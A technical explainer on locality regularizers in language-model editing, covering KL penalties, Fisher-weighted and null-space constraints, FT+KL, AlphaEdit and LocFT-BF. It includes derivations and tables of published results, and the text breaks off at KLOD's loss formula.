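# KL-divergence and locality regularizers in gradient-based model editing

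## The editing task and the terms it uses

Model editing alters a trained language model's weights, the numbers set by training, to change its answer to a chosen question while trying to preserve the rest of its behavior. Developers use it when a fact has gone out of date or the model learned a wrong one, and retraining from scratch would cost too much. For example, on 20 July 2026 the British government published both *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* and *Andy Burnham's first speech as Prime Minister*. A model trained only on text from before that day will still answer "Starmer" when asked who the UK's prime minister is, and an edit should change that answer to "Burnham".

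Researchers have long used the office of UK prime minister as a stock example, updating the names as the office changes hands. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaces Theresa May with Boris Johnson, and *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) replaces Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer. The 2026 version uses five inputs to show what the edit should affect.

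| Input | Kind | Answer wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | edit input | Andy Burnham (the edit target) |
| Who is the UK PM? | paraphrase, in scope | Andy Burnham |
| Where did Andy Burnham go to university? | related, but out of scope | same as before |
| Why is the sky blue? | unrelated, out of scope | same as before |
| How do I make a nerve agent at home? | harmful request, out of scope | a refusal, same as before |

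The first four rows follow a diagram that Mitchell (2022) showed to a Stanford class in *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, except that the diagram has Johnson where the table has Burnham. The fifth row adds a harmful request because safety training leads many models to decline such requests, and a correction about prime ministers should not change that.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. This includes more than paraphrases. If the edit changes who the UK prime minister is, "True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister" is in scope, even though the right answer is "false" and not the edit target. A question about the prime minister's spouse is also in scope, though it takes two steps of inference. All other inputs are out of scope,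 and those that closely resemble the edit input are the hard ones. In a lecture, Mitchell places "Who is the UK deputy PM?" near the boundary of the scope and says this is where edits fail in practice.

The boundary is not always clear. A new prime minister may well appoint a new deputy, so the old answer to the deputy question may also be wrong, but the edit doesn't provide a new answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. They therefore define it through the dataset, using one function to sample in-scope inputs for each edit and another to sample out-of-scope inputs. The editor learns the boundary that these samples imply.

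### From probabilities to a weight change

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of some 10,000 to 100,000. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out, the network computes one score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

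p(v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the text before it. If the model assigns "Andy" a probability of 0.04 after the question, and "Burnham" 0.5 after "Andy", the full name has a probability of 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

Fine-tuning raises that number. It starts from a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the edit target, which is 3.91 at a probability of 0.02 and 0.11 at 0.9. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. One step of training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights:

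new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The simplest form of editing repeats this gradient step until the edit target becomes the model's most likely answer. Mitchell and colleagues allowed at most 100 steps in their 2021 comparisons. KnowledgeEditor and MEND, each a separately trained network, also start from this gradient but transform it before applying it.

The loss refers only to the edit input, but minimizing it changes weights that the model uses for every question. Aboulalaâ explains that training on one context carries over to others because the network maps contexts with similar continuations to nearby internal vectors. An editor relies on this transfer to change the answer to "Who is the UK PM?", but the same transfer can also cause the model to give the new answer to questions that should have kept the old one.

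### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers judge an edit by its reliability, generality and locality. Mitchell and colleagues named these properties in 2021, and recent work such as *ROSE* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, still uses them as metrics. Reliability means that the edited model gives the edit target for the edit input. Generality means that it also does so for equivalent inputs. Locality is the degree to which the edited model behaves as before on out-of-scope inputs. Edit success combines reliability and generality by measuring the share of edit inputs and their paraphrases for which the edited model gives the edit target.

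The vocabulary had not settled in 2021, and *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021), one of the central papers, uses it differently. There, "generality" is the ability to edit a model that was not specially prepared for editing, "reliability" covers both changing the fact and leaving the rest unchanged, and "consistency" means agreement across paraphrases.

Any two of the three properties are easy to achieve without the third. A model that answers "Andy Burnham" to every question in the table has perfect reliability and generality but lacks locality. A lookup table that stores the exact wording of the edit input has perfect reliability and locality but fails on paraphrases. In a lecture, Mitchell calls the first failure overgeneralizing and the second undergeneralizing.

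Locality measures how closely the edited model matches the original, whether or not the original's answers were correct. *HoReN* (2026) does this by counting the output tokens on which the two models agree. The alternative is drawdown, the loss of accuracy (or rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on other data after the edit. Drawdown can miss changes from one wrong answer to another. The small question-answering model that Mitchell and colleagues used for their illustrations got only about 25% of its questions right, and it could swap every wrong answer for a different wrong answer with no drawdown. In one of their examples, after an edit that made Andrés Manuel López Obrador the president of Mexico, the model also named him as vice president. It had named someone else before the edit, and both answers were wrong. De Cao and colleagues had a practical reason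 to count such changes: people who run a model in production may have tested its existing answers at length, and may have built other software on its probabilities.

Evaluators also choose how far from the edited fact to test locality. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) splits locality into a related part, which covers other facts about the same entity, and an unrelated part, which covers general abilities such as mathematical reasoning. The university question tests the related part. A refusal fits neither part well, because it is a response to a kind of request, which can be about any subject.

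### The KL divergence and its direction

Agreement between top answers is a coarse measure, because probabilities can move a long way before the top answer changes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares all the probabilities at once. Write p for the original model's probabilities on some input and q for the edited model's. Then

KL(original || edited) = Σ_v p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

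The sum runs over all possible outputs v. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

The possible outputs for the harmful request in the table can be sorted into two groups, refusals and everything else. If the original model refuses with probability 0.98 and the edited model with probability 0.50, the refusal term is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.50) = 0.659 and the other term is 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.50) = −0.064. The divergence is their sum, 0.595, or about 0.60 nats. Counting each output separately could raise this figure but not lower it.

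The order of the two models matters because exchanging p and q changes the result. Mitchell and colleagues and De Cao and colleagues both put the original model first, which weights each output by its probability under that model. The penalty therefore falls on an edited model that assigns low probability to outputs that were likely under the original. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Putting the teacher first penalizes the student for assigning low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher. If the student comes first, the penalty is for producing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, and the teacher's answers that the student never produces are not counted.

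The drop from 0.98 to 0.50 alone does not show the advantage of putting the original first. The same example appears further down the table.

| Edited model's refusal probability | Original first (nats) | Edited first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 0.10 | 2.16 | 3.20 |
| 0.02 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| 0.001 | 6.67 | 3.90 |

The reversed order gives the larger divergence while the edited model's refusal probability is above 0.02. Below that, the divergence with the original model first grows without limit as the refusal probability approaches zero, while the reversed divergence levels off near 3.91.

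The gradients differ even more. With the original first, the derivative with respect to an output's logit is q − p, which at a refusal probability of 0.001 is −0.979, a strong pull back toward refusing. For the reversed order, *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives a gradient that has q itself as a factor. The same case then gives about −0.011, so a model that has almost stopped refusing would get about one ninetieth of the correction.

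With the original first, a behavior that the original model almost never showed can become fairly common with little penalty, which also matters for safety. If an output's probability rises from 0.0001 in the original model to 0.05 in the edited one, that adds about 0.05 nats with the original first and 0.26 with the order reversed. Researchers outside editing often prefer the reversed order. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), for example, found that it worked better for training models on mathematics. The term "KL penalty" does not specify the order, so readers need to check the formula. De Cao and colleagues describe their divergence as running from the updated model to the original, but their formula has the original first.

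The divergence also detects changes that comparing top answers misses. If the probability of refusing a request falls from 0.98 to 0.51, refusal is still the most likely output, so agreement stays perfect, but the divergence is 0.58 nats. A model that samples its answers according to their probabilities, as deployed chat models commonly do, would now comply with the request about half the time.

### The data and the finite sample

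Four datasets recur in this work. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) consists of questions about named entities and their paraphrases. De Cao and colleagues took their zsRE edit targets from the model's own lower-ranked answers. CounterFact's edits replace true facts with false ones. Pohl and colleagues explain that this is because zsRE was too easy a test, since unedited models often already gave its correct answers high scores. Natural Questions is a question-answering dataset, and Mitchell and colleagues drew unrelated questions from it when they edited models trained on it. FEVER consists of factual claims that a model judges true or false, so each edit reverses a single verdict.

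An editor needs such data because nobody can check locality in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 possible inputs of ten tokens, and real prompts are far longer. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still too many to check, and nearly all of them are out of scope for any given edit. De Cao and colleagues aim to keep "all other predictions" unchanged, and approximate this with a finite dataset. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) compute the divergence on a locality input, which is an out-of-scope input drawn at random. A model that writes free text also has unlimited possible answers to even one question, so De Cao and colleagues compute the divergence over a limited set of likely answers.

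A KL penalty, the term that an editor adds to its loss to limit this divergence, is thus an average over a sample of inputs. Two edited models can score identically on all of those inputs and behave differently on others. Random sampling helps much less with rare kinds of input than with common ones. If harmful requests made up one in ten thousand of the available inputs, a random sample of a thousand would contain none about nine times in ten. In that case the loss has no term for refusals, and the model will keep refusing harmful requests after the edit only if the weights that produce refusals are also used for the sampled inputs, or if the edit doesn't change those weights.

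## Holding the weights still or holding the outputs still

An editor doesn't need to sample locality inputs if it limits the change in the weights instead of the outputs. A model whose weights have hardly changed should behave much as before on every input, including those a sample would have missed. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* on BERT, a language model that fills in masked words and has 110 million weights in its base version.

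Ideally, they wrote, an editor would limit the average rise in loss on all the facts that should stay the same:

(1/n) Σ [ L(x′; θ) − L(x′; θ₀) ] ≤ δ

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the edited ones, and x′ runs over n training samples about unmodified facts. Enforcing this during training is expensive, so they replaced it with a limit on how far the weights move:

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

The distance can be measured with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the L∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single weight. If a gradient step takes the weights past the limit δ, the editor brings them back. Under L2 it shrinks all the changes by a common factor, and under L∞ it clips each weight's change to between −δ and δ. In experiments, L∞ gave more stable results. It also allows a large total change, since moving 110 million weights by 0.001 each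 gives an L2 distance of about 10.5.

The outcome depends on the choice of δ. Zhu and colleagues changed 32 facts in BERT by training only its first block of layers. Before the edit, the model got 28.85% of all facts right.

| L∞ limit δ | Accuracy on the modified facts (%) | Accuracy on the unmodified facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63 | 27.78 |
| 0.002 | 58.13 | 23.51 |
| 0.004 | 71.25 | 17.69 |
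| none | 75.00 | 0.30 |

Without a limit, the model lost nearly all its accuracy on the other facts in the test after 32 edits. A limit of 0.004 prevented most of that loss and kept most of the edits, but accuracy on the other facts still fell by more than a third. Mixing unmodified facts into the training batches hardly improved the results.

### KnowledgeEditor's test of the two limits

De Cao and colleagues objected that constraining the norm of a weight change doesn't account for how the weights determine the outputs. Because a network is highly nonlinear, even a very small weight change may alter its answers to many inputs. To test this, they trained KnowledgeEditor, their network that produces weight changes, once with an L2 limit on the change and once with a limit on the KL divergence. They also ran the L∞ method of Zhu and colleagues, choosing the δ that gave the highest sum of successful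 edits and retained predictions.

| Editor | Fact-checking: edits that succeeded | Fact-checking: other predictions kept | Question answering: edits that succeeded | Question answering: other predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 86.95 | 100.0 | 67.55 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all layers | 100.0 | 94.07 | 80.65 | 95.56 |
| Zhu and colleagues, first layer | 100.0 | 99.44 | 81.44 | 92.86 |
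| KnowledgeEditor, L2 limit | 99.10 | 45.10 | 99.10 | 46.66 |
| KnowledgeEditor, KL limit | 98.80 | 98.14 | 94.65 | 98.73 |

With the L2 limit, KnowledgeEditor kept only 45.10% of the other predictions, far fewer than fine-tuning with no limit. Part of the reason may be that fine-tuning stops as soon as the answer changes, whereas a trained editor learns whatever small weight change is most effective. In fact-checking, where every verdict is either true or false, a small weight change can reverse a verdict by pushing the scores of all claims in the same direction. The low retention and the editor's 99.01% success on paraphrases are both consistent with something like this.

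The much better L∞ results show that a tight enough weight limit protects other predictions, but in question answering it also blocked about a fifth of the edits. In fact-checking, first-layer editing scored 99.44% against KnowledgeEditor's 98.14%, but its edits carried over to only 40.30% of paraphrases, compared with 82.69% for KnowledgeEditor with the KL limit.

De Cao and colleagues drew the inputs for the constraint and the inputs for the test from the same two datasets, which gave the KL version an advantage. Their result therefore shows that a KL limit on some factual claims protects the verdicts on other factual claims, but it provides no evidence about whether, for example, a model edited this way would still refuse a harmful request.

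### The KL divergence of a small weight change

For small edits the two choices turn out to be closely related. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, give the derivation in full. Write p(y|x) for the original model's probability of output y on input x, and d for the list of weight changes. As a function of d, the KL divergence on x is

KL(d) = Σ_y p(y|x) · [ ln p(y|x) − ln p_d(y|x) ]

where p_d is the model with weights θ₀ + d. A Taylor expansion around d = 0 has three terms to work out.

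1. The constant term is zero, because the two models are identical at d = 0.
2. The linear term is also zero. The gradient of KL(d) at that point is −Σ_y p(y|x) ∇ ln p(y|x), which equals −Σ_y ∇p(y|x). Probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero.
3. The second derivative is −Σ_y p(y|x) ∇² ln p(y|x). Write s(y,x) for the gradient ∇ ln p(y|x). Since ∇² ln p = ∇²p/p − s s′, and the ∇²p terms again sum to zero, what remains is Σ_y p(y|x) s(y,x) s(y,x)′.

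The average of this last matrix over the sampled inputs is the Fisher matrix F, and so

average KL ≈ ½ d′Fd

d′Fd is the average of (s·d)² over inputs and outputs, and s·d is approximately the change in an output's log-probability. The KL divergence of a small edit is therefore about half the mean squared change in log-probability. If a fact-checker gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and an edit raises the claim's logit by 0.2, the formula and the exact calculation both give 0.0050 nats. For a rise of 4, the formula gives 2.0 nats and the exact value is 1.32, so the formula is only a rough guide for large changes. To this order, the KL divergence is also the same in both directions, and the two directions differ noticeably only when the probabilities have moved a long way.

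An L2 penalty has the same form with the identity matrix in place of F. It treats all directions in weight space alike, while the KL divergence depends on how much a change in each direction affects the model's outputs on the sampled inputs. This difference makes De Cao and colleagues' objection precise. A weight change of length 0.01 produces a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats along a direction where F has an eigenvalue of 10,000, and about five billionths of a nat where the eigenvalue is 0.0001. A limit on length that is tight enough for the first direction is needlessly tight for the second.

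The formula also shows that a KL penalty doesn't constrain the weights along a direction d if moving along it leaves the outputs on every sampled input unchanged. In that case Fd = 0, and since Fd is the penalty's gradient, the edit loss alone determines how far the weights move along d. The model's refusals and factual answers on inputs outside the sample can both depend on such a direction.

The number of free directions depends on how many possible outputs the model has. Each claim given to a two-verdict fact-checker contributes a single direction to F, so a thousand claims restrict at most 1,000 directions out of 110 million. One next-token prediction from a vocabulary of 50,000 can contribute up to 49,999, which by count alone leaves far fewer directions free. However, most of those directions have very little effect on the outputs. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026)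 cites several studies finding that a trained network's loss curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest.

### Elastic weight consolidation, null spaces and low curvature

The Fisher matrix entered this field from continual learning, where the aim is to teach a network a new task without erasing an old one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation for this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). The loss, as *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) states it, is

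loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ_i F_ii (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

The penalty for changing a weight is large if the old task is sensitive to that weight and small if it is not. The sum uses only the diagonal of F, since the full matrix has a row and a column for every weight in the model. The diagonal leaves out how weights act together. If an output depends on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, yet the diagonal penalty is positive. If both rise by the same amount, the diagonal penalty is half of the true value. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues tried a Fisher-based limit and found that it did no better than L∞. They estimated the Fisher information from batches of 128 examples, which may have made it less accurate, because gradients from different examples partly cancel when they are averaged before squaring.

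Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the spring with a prohibition. Their method treats a weight matrix W in one of the model's feed-forward layers as a memory. A vector called a key encodes a subject and a relation, such as "UK" and "prime minister", and W turns it into a value that leads to the answer. Let K₀ hold the keys of the facts to preserve. If an edit Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

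(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's output for all of those facts stays exactly the same, however large Δ is. AlphaEdit ensures this by multiplying every edit by a projector P, which removes the directions that the keys in K₀ occupy. It builds K₀ from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts.

AlphaEdit's exact condition is stricter than requiring a low KL divergence. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every edit the condition allows also lies in the null space of the loss curvature, which for language models equals the Fisher matrix. If a layer's output does not change, nothing computed from it changes either. The reverse does not hold, because later layers may be insensitive to a change in that output.

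CrispEdit, their own editor, therefore works with the curvature directly. It removes from each gradient step the directions in which the loss on a reference sample curves most, and keeps the rest. After 3,000 zsRE edits with CrispEdit, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% before editing. The score fell to 45.5% with AlphaEdit and to 50.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Ikram and colleagues had computed the curvature on Wikipedia text, not on mathematics, and found that as few as 100 samples were enough to preserve general abilities. The directions that matter for Wikipedia text must therefore overlap considerably with those that matter for solving mathematics problems, which is evidence against the view that an editor protects only what it samples.

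AlphaEdit's guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that with 100,000 facts the keys usually occupy every direction to some extent, so only a zero edit satisfies ΔK₀ = 0 exactly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues of K₀K₀′ below 0.01 as zero, which means each edit slightly disturbs the preserved facts. Liu and colleagues found that this disturbance grew over 2,000 edits, often exceeding that of MEMIT, an older method that protects the same kind of keys with an ordinary penalty. BetaEdit restores that penalty and keeps the projection.

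A guarantee for K₀ also does not extend to every other fact. On CounterFact, specificity is the share of questions about neighboring facts for which the right answer remains more likely than the edit target. Fang and colleagues report that it fell from 89.48% to 67.88% after 2,000 edits to Llama 3. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment and got 68.96%. It also found that AlphaEdit's performance remained steady up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and that large-scale editing weakened refusals as well as general abilities.

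### How much AlphaEdit's projection contributes

Yang and colleagues found that at AlphaEdit's default threshold, the projector is almost the identity matrix, so it barely alters an edit. It removes only the directions with eigenvalues above the threshold, which were a few dozen out of many thousands. When they switched the projector off and kept everything else the same, edit success, success on paraphrases and specificity barely changed over most of the range of settings they tried.

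What did matter was a term that Fang and colleagues had added to make the calculation converge. AlphaEdit minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

The first part fits the new facts, with keys K₁ and desired values V₁, and the second protects earlier edits, whose keys are K_p. The third penalizes the size of the weight change, scaled by λ, which the original method sets to 1. At λ = 0.00001, the weight changes grew by many orders of magnitude as edits accumulated, and the model broke down. They stayed bounded at λ = 0.001 and above. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by only 0.81 points on Llama 3 and 1.56 on Qwen2.5.

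If P is nearly the identity, the third term is nearly an L2 penalty on the weights. So in its default form, AlphaEdit owes much of its stability to holding the weights still, and the 100,000 Wikipedia facts have little effect on which behavior stays fixed. But the ablation measured only the three editing scores, so the projector could still help with abilities those scores miss. BetaEdit's results also suggest that limiting weight change helps stability. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty for disturbing earlier edits also preserved general abilities, which they attribute to a smaller total weight change.

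A stronger projection does not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that P removed more directions, specificity rose but edit success fell sharply, because the edits depended on some of the removed directions. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) derives that, for a single edit, the constrained update achieves only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the planned change. With no earlier edits to protect, ρ is the squared length of the part of the key that survives the projection. An edit achieves half of its planned change when ρ = 1 and one eleventh when ρ = 0.1.

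FisherEdit, the alternative from Yang and colleagues, drops the projector and replaces the uniform penalty with λ Σ F_ij Δ_ij². Elastic weight consolidation uses the same penalty, but FisherEdit can solve for the edit directly instead of taking gradient steps. It estimates the diagonal of F from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For each weight, it squares the gradient of the loss on the correct answer and averages over the questions. This approximates the F in the derivation, which averages over all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities.

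After about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, specificity was 75.68% with the Fisher weights and 72.22% with equal weights. Replacing the largest 1% of the Fisher values with the median removed about half of that advantage, so a small set of sensitive weights accounts for much of the effect. FisherEdit's gain over AlphaEdit is less certain. Its lead in specificity was 2.43 points in a single run but only 0.16 points over three random orderings of the edits, and most of the remaining improvement was on paraphrases. Yang and colleagues describe the calibration set as a "control knob" and suggest computing F on worked reasoning if the editor should protect reasoning. By the same logic, a matrix computed on exam questions assigns a low penalty to any weight that matters only for other kinds of request.

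### A penalty or a constraint with a margin

The methods also differ in whether they trade off preservation against the edit or set a fixed limit on the damage. A penalty adds λ × KL to the edit loss, and the editor minimizes the sum. A constraint requires KL ≤ m, where the margin m is the largest divergence allowed. De Cao and colleagues criticized Sinitsin and colleagues' earlier editor for penalizing divergence from the original model rather than constraining it.

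Suppose that moving a distance t along some direction lowers the edit loss by gt and causes a KL divergence of ½ft². With a penalty of weight λ, the best distance is t = g/(λf), which leaves a divergence of g²/(2λ²f). Doubling g therefore quadruples the divergence if λ and f stay the same. With a margin, the divergence cannot exceed m for any g, but an edit that needs a larger divergence may fail.

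A neural network cannot solve such a constrained problem exactly, so De Cao and colleagues used a Lagrangian relaxation. In its general form, this adds α(KL − m) to the loss and adjusts α during training. The multiplier α rises while the divergence is above the margin m and falls, though never below zero, while the divergence is below it. A very small initial margin may prevent training from converging, so they started with a larger one and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever the editor was changing more than 90% of the predictions it was meant to change.

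Another reason Ikram and colleagues prefer a constraint is that a penalty requires the editor to keep computing gradients on the reference sample, which is usually far larger than the set of edits. Their method, CrispEdit, computes the curvature once and reuses it for later edits. Yang and colleagues chose a penalty because a hard projection blocks some directions entirely, even when an edit needs only a small movement along them.

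A margin on the average KL divergence allows the divergence on a single input to far exceed the margin. If the average over 1,000 locality inputs may be at most 0.01 nats, the divergence on one input can reach 10 nats as long as the outputs for the other 999 do not change. KnowledgeEditor also applies the constraint only while training the editor. The trained editor produces each weight change in a single pass, without checking whether that edit stays within the margin.

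## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty measures the divergence during the edit itself, so the gradient steps that train the model on a new answer also discourage changes to its old behavior. Unlike KnowledgeEditor, it needs no second network. In 2021 Mitchell and colleagues used this method, which they called FT+KL, as a baseline for MEND.

### The procedure

An FT+KL editor makes one edit as follows.

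1. Keep the original model, or its outputs, for comparison.
2. Compute the edit loss, −ln q(edit target | edit input), where q stands for the edited model's probabilities.
3. Draw a locality input and compute KL(original || edited) on it.
4. Add the two: loss = c × edit loss + KL.
5. Take one gradient step on this loss, changing only the chosen layers.
6. Repeat from the edit loss onward until the edit target is the model's most likely answer or 100 steps have passed.

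If the locality inputs are chosen in advance, an editor can run the original model on them once and store the output probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the probabilities for 1,000 inputs of 20 tokens take up 2 gigabytes. Mitchell and colleagues instead drew a new locality input at every step, which requires a frozen copy of the model. At two bytes per weight, a copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes. Either method requires other data during the edit, whereas plain fine-tuning requires only the edit input and target.

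The KL term is an approximation because comparing the two models over every possible answer to a question would take too much computation. Mitchell and colleagues instead compared the models' next-token probabilities at each token of the dataset's answer and took the average. For example, one locality question asks which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to, and they compared the models only along the answer "EastEnders". The average does not include changes that appear only after the model has begun a different answer.

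They set c to 0.01, and to 0.001 for GPT-J, a text-generating model with 6 billion weights. Dividing the loss by c gives the more familiar form, edit loss + λ × KL, where λ is 100, or 1,000 for GPT-J. The penalty had to be this heavy because the KL term helped little at larger values of c.

For GPT-style models, the editor changed only the feed-forward layers in the last three blocks, which generally gave better edits than changing the attention layers. A higher learning rate made edits faster but did more damage to other behavior.

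### The penalty starts at zero

The penalty does not change the direction of the first step, which is the same as in plain fine-tuning even if that direction damages refusals or other facts. Before the edit begins, the two models are identical, so the KL divergence's gradient with respect to the logits, q − p, is zero for every output on every input, and so is its gradient with respect to the weights. This is true for any penalty weight. A small c only shortens the step. Under ordinary gradient descent, c = 0.01 makes it a hundredth as long.

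After the first step, the gradient of the penalty is roughly Fd, the Fisher matrix times the change in the weights, so it grows with the distance moved. In the one-direction example from the previous section, a penalty of weight λ balances the edit at a distance t* = g/(λf), and gradient descent with learning rate η approaches that point gradually:

distance after k steps = t* × [1 − (1 − ηλf)^k]

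Without the penalty, the distance is t* × ηλf × k. The table uses ηλf = 0.05 and measures distances in units of t*.

| Gradient steps | Distance with the penalty | Distance without it | Divergence with the penalty, as a share of the divergence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.00 | 4% |

If the edit succeeds after five steps, the penalty has removed less than a fifth of the divergence. These figures are only illustrative, because a real edit loss flattens as the target becomes likely, but in any short edit the penalty has few steps in which to reduce the divergence.

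Training can instead overshoot along weight directions that strongly affect the model's outputs on the locality inputs. If ηλf is 1.5, the first step overshoots the balance point by half the initial distance, and the second step pulls the weights back. An editor that stops as soon as the edit target becomes the most likely answer may stop before that correction. If ηλf is above 2, each step lands farther from the balance point and training breaks down.

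Short edits also use very few locality inputs. With one new input per step, a ten-step edit draws ten, but the first has no effect because the penalty's gradient is zero at that step, so only nine inputs determine what the penalty protects. A lower learning rate helps because the weights take more steps to move the same distance. CrispEdit and FisherEdit avoid the problem by computing the curvature before the edit, which lets them restrict even the first change to the weights.

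### What FT+KL gained and lost

Mitchell and colleagues compared FT+KL with plain fine-tuning on seven models, all small or old by current standards. For the three that generate text, they measured damage as the rise in perplexity.

| Model | Edit success, plain | Edit success, FT+KL | Perplexity rise, plain | Perplexity rise, FT+KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 (82 million weights) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.059 |
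| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.195 | 0.026 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

On GPT-Neo, the penalty reduced the perplexity rise by 87% and the number of successful edits by about a quarter. On GPT-J, it reduced the perplexity rise by only 13% and edit success by more than half. GPT-J also used c = 0.001, which gave its edit loss a tenth of the weight it had on the other models. Some of its edits may have reached the step limit before they succeeded.

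The other four models answered questions or checked facts, and their accuracy on other data fell by less than 0.001 with or without the penalty, so the penalty had no measurable benefit for accuracy. It still lowered edit success, from 0.76 to 0.64 on BERT and from 0.87 to 0.85 on T5-XXL, the largest model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that edits did little damage to the T5 models because these may not have finished learning to answer questions, so an edit also served as a little extra training.

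The penalty lowers edit success because the edit and the locality inputs depend on some of the same weights. When the edit loss and the penalty balance, the weights have moved far in directions that hardly affect the locality inputs and very little in directions that affect them strongly. Moving in directions that hardly affect the locality inputs may be enough to change the answer to one exact wording. A paraphrase has less in common with the edit input, so changing its answer probably requires changing features that many questions share, and the penalty is highest for those changes. Edit success counts paraphrases, and Mitchell and colleagues saw fine-tuning fail on some of them even without the penalty.

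### LocFT-BF and the order of training

Results like these gave fine-tuning a reputation as a weak baseline. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that its poor performance was largely due to how researchers had applied it. (This is a different team from the one behind FisherEdit.) Researchers had trained on one edit until it succeeded, then moved on to the next without returning to earlier ones, which the paper calls depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, passing through all the examples many times in shuffled order.

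They made the same 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 with depth-first and breadth-first training, keeping everything else the same. Breadth-first training raised success on the edit inputs from 75.3% to 99.7%, and on paraphrases from 67.2% to 91.8%. To see why, they divided the edits into five groups. By the end of depth-first training, the model gave the edit target for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. After five breadth-first passes, the figure was at least 97% for every group.

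Breadth-first training on one example at a time still harmed general abilities. Larger batches reduced the harm considerably but slightly worsened performance on paraphrases. A batch averages the gradients of many edits, so the peculiarities of any single edit have less effect on each step.

Yang and colleagues then searched for the best place to edit. In Llama 3 they tried five choices of module in each of 32 layers, for a total of 160 locations. Nearly all of them gave almost perfect success on the edit inputs, so this measure did little to identify the best location. Success on paraphrases was highest when they edited early layers. The model kept its general abilities best when they edited later layers, and when they confined the edit to a single feed-forward matrix. They gave priority to general abilities and chose a layer 22 matrix that holds about 59 million of the model's 8 billion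 weights.

The resulting method, LocFT-BF, has no KL term and no limit on the size of the weight change, yet it scaled further than earlier editors. After 100,000 zsRE edits, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edit inputs and 57.6% of the paraphrases, and its average score on five general benchmarks had fallen only from 64.84 to 62.54.

Breadth-first training requires all the edits at once. When a new one arrives, the developer has to add it to the earlier ones and train again, or save up several and train on them together. This is practical at under a second per edit, but it differs from the setting in which a developer applies corrections one after another without storing them.

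Yang and colleagues also replaced the usual locality test with the benchmark average, which they consider a more direct and rigorous check on side effects. A later group ran the locality test on LocFT-BF and found that, after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the edited model's top predictions on the locality inputs matched the original model's only 1.87% of the time.

### How KLOD works

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) keeps LocFT-BF's training order and single matrix but replaces the loss. Jeong, Kim and Kang object that the standard edit loss keeps falling as the target's probability approaches 1, so training continues to raise that probability even when it is already high enough. They also object that the loss ignores which other tokens lose probability when the target gains it.

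KLOD's loss is

loss = capped target loss + 0.6 × non-target KL + 1.2 × prompt KL

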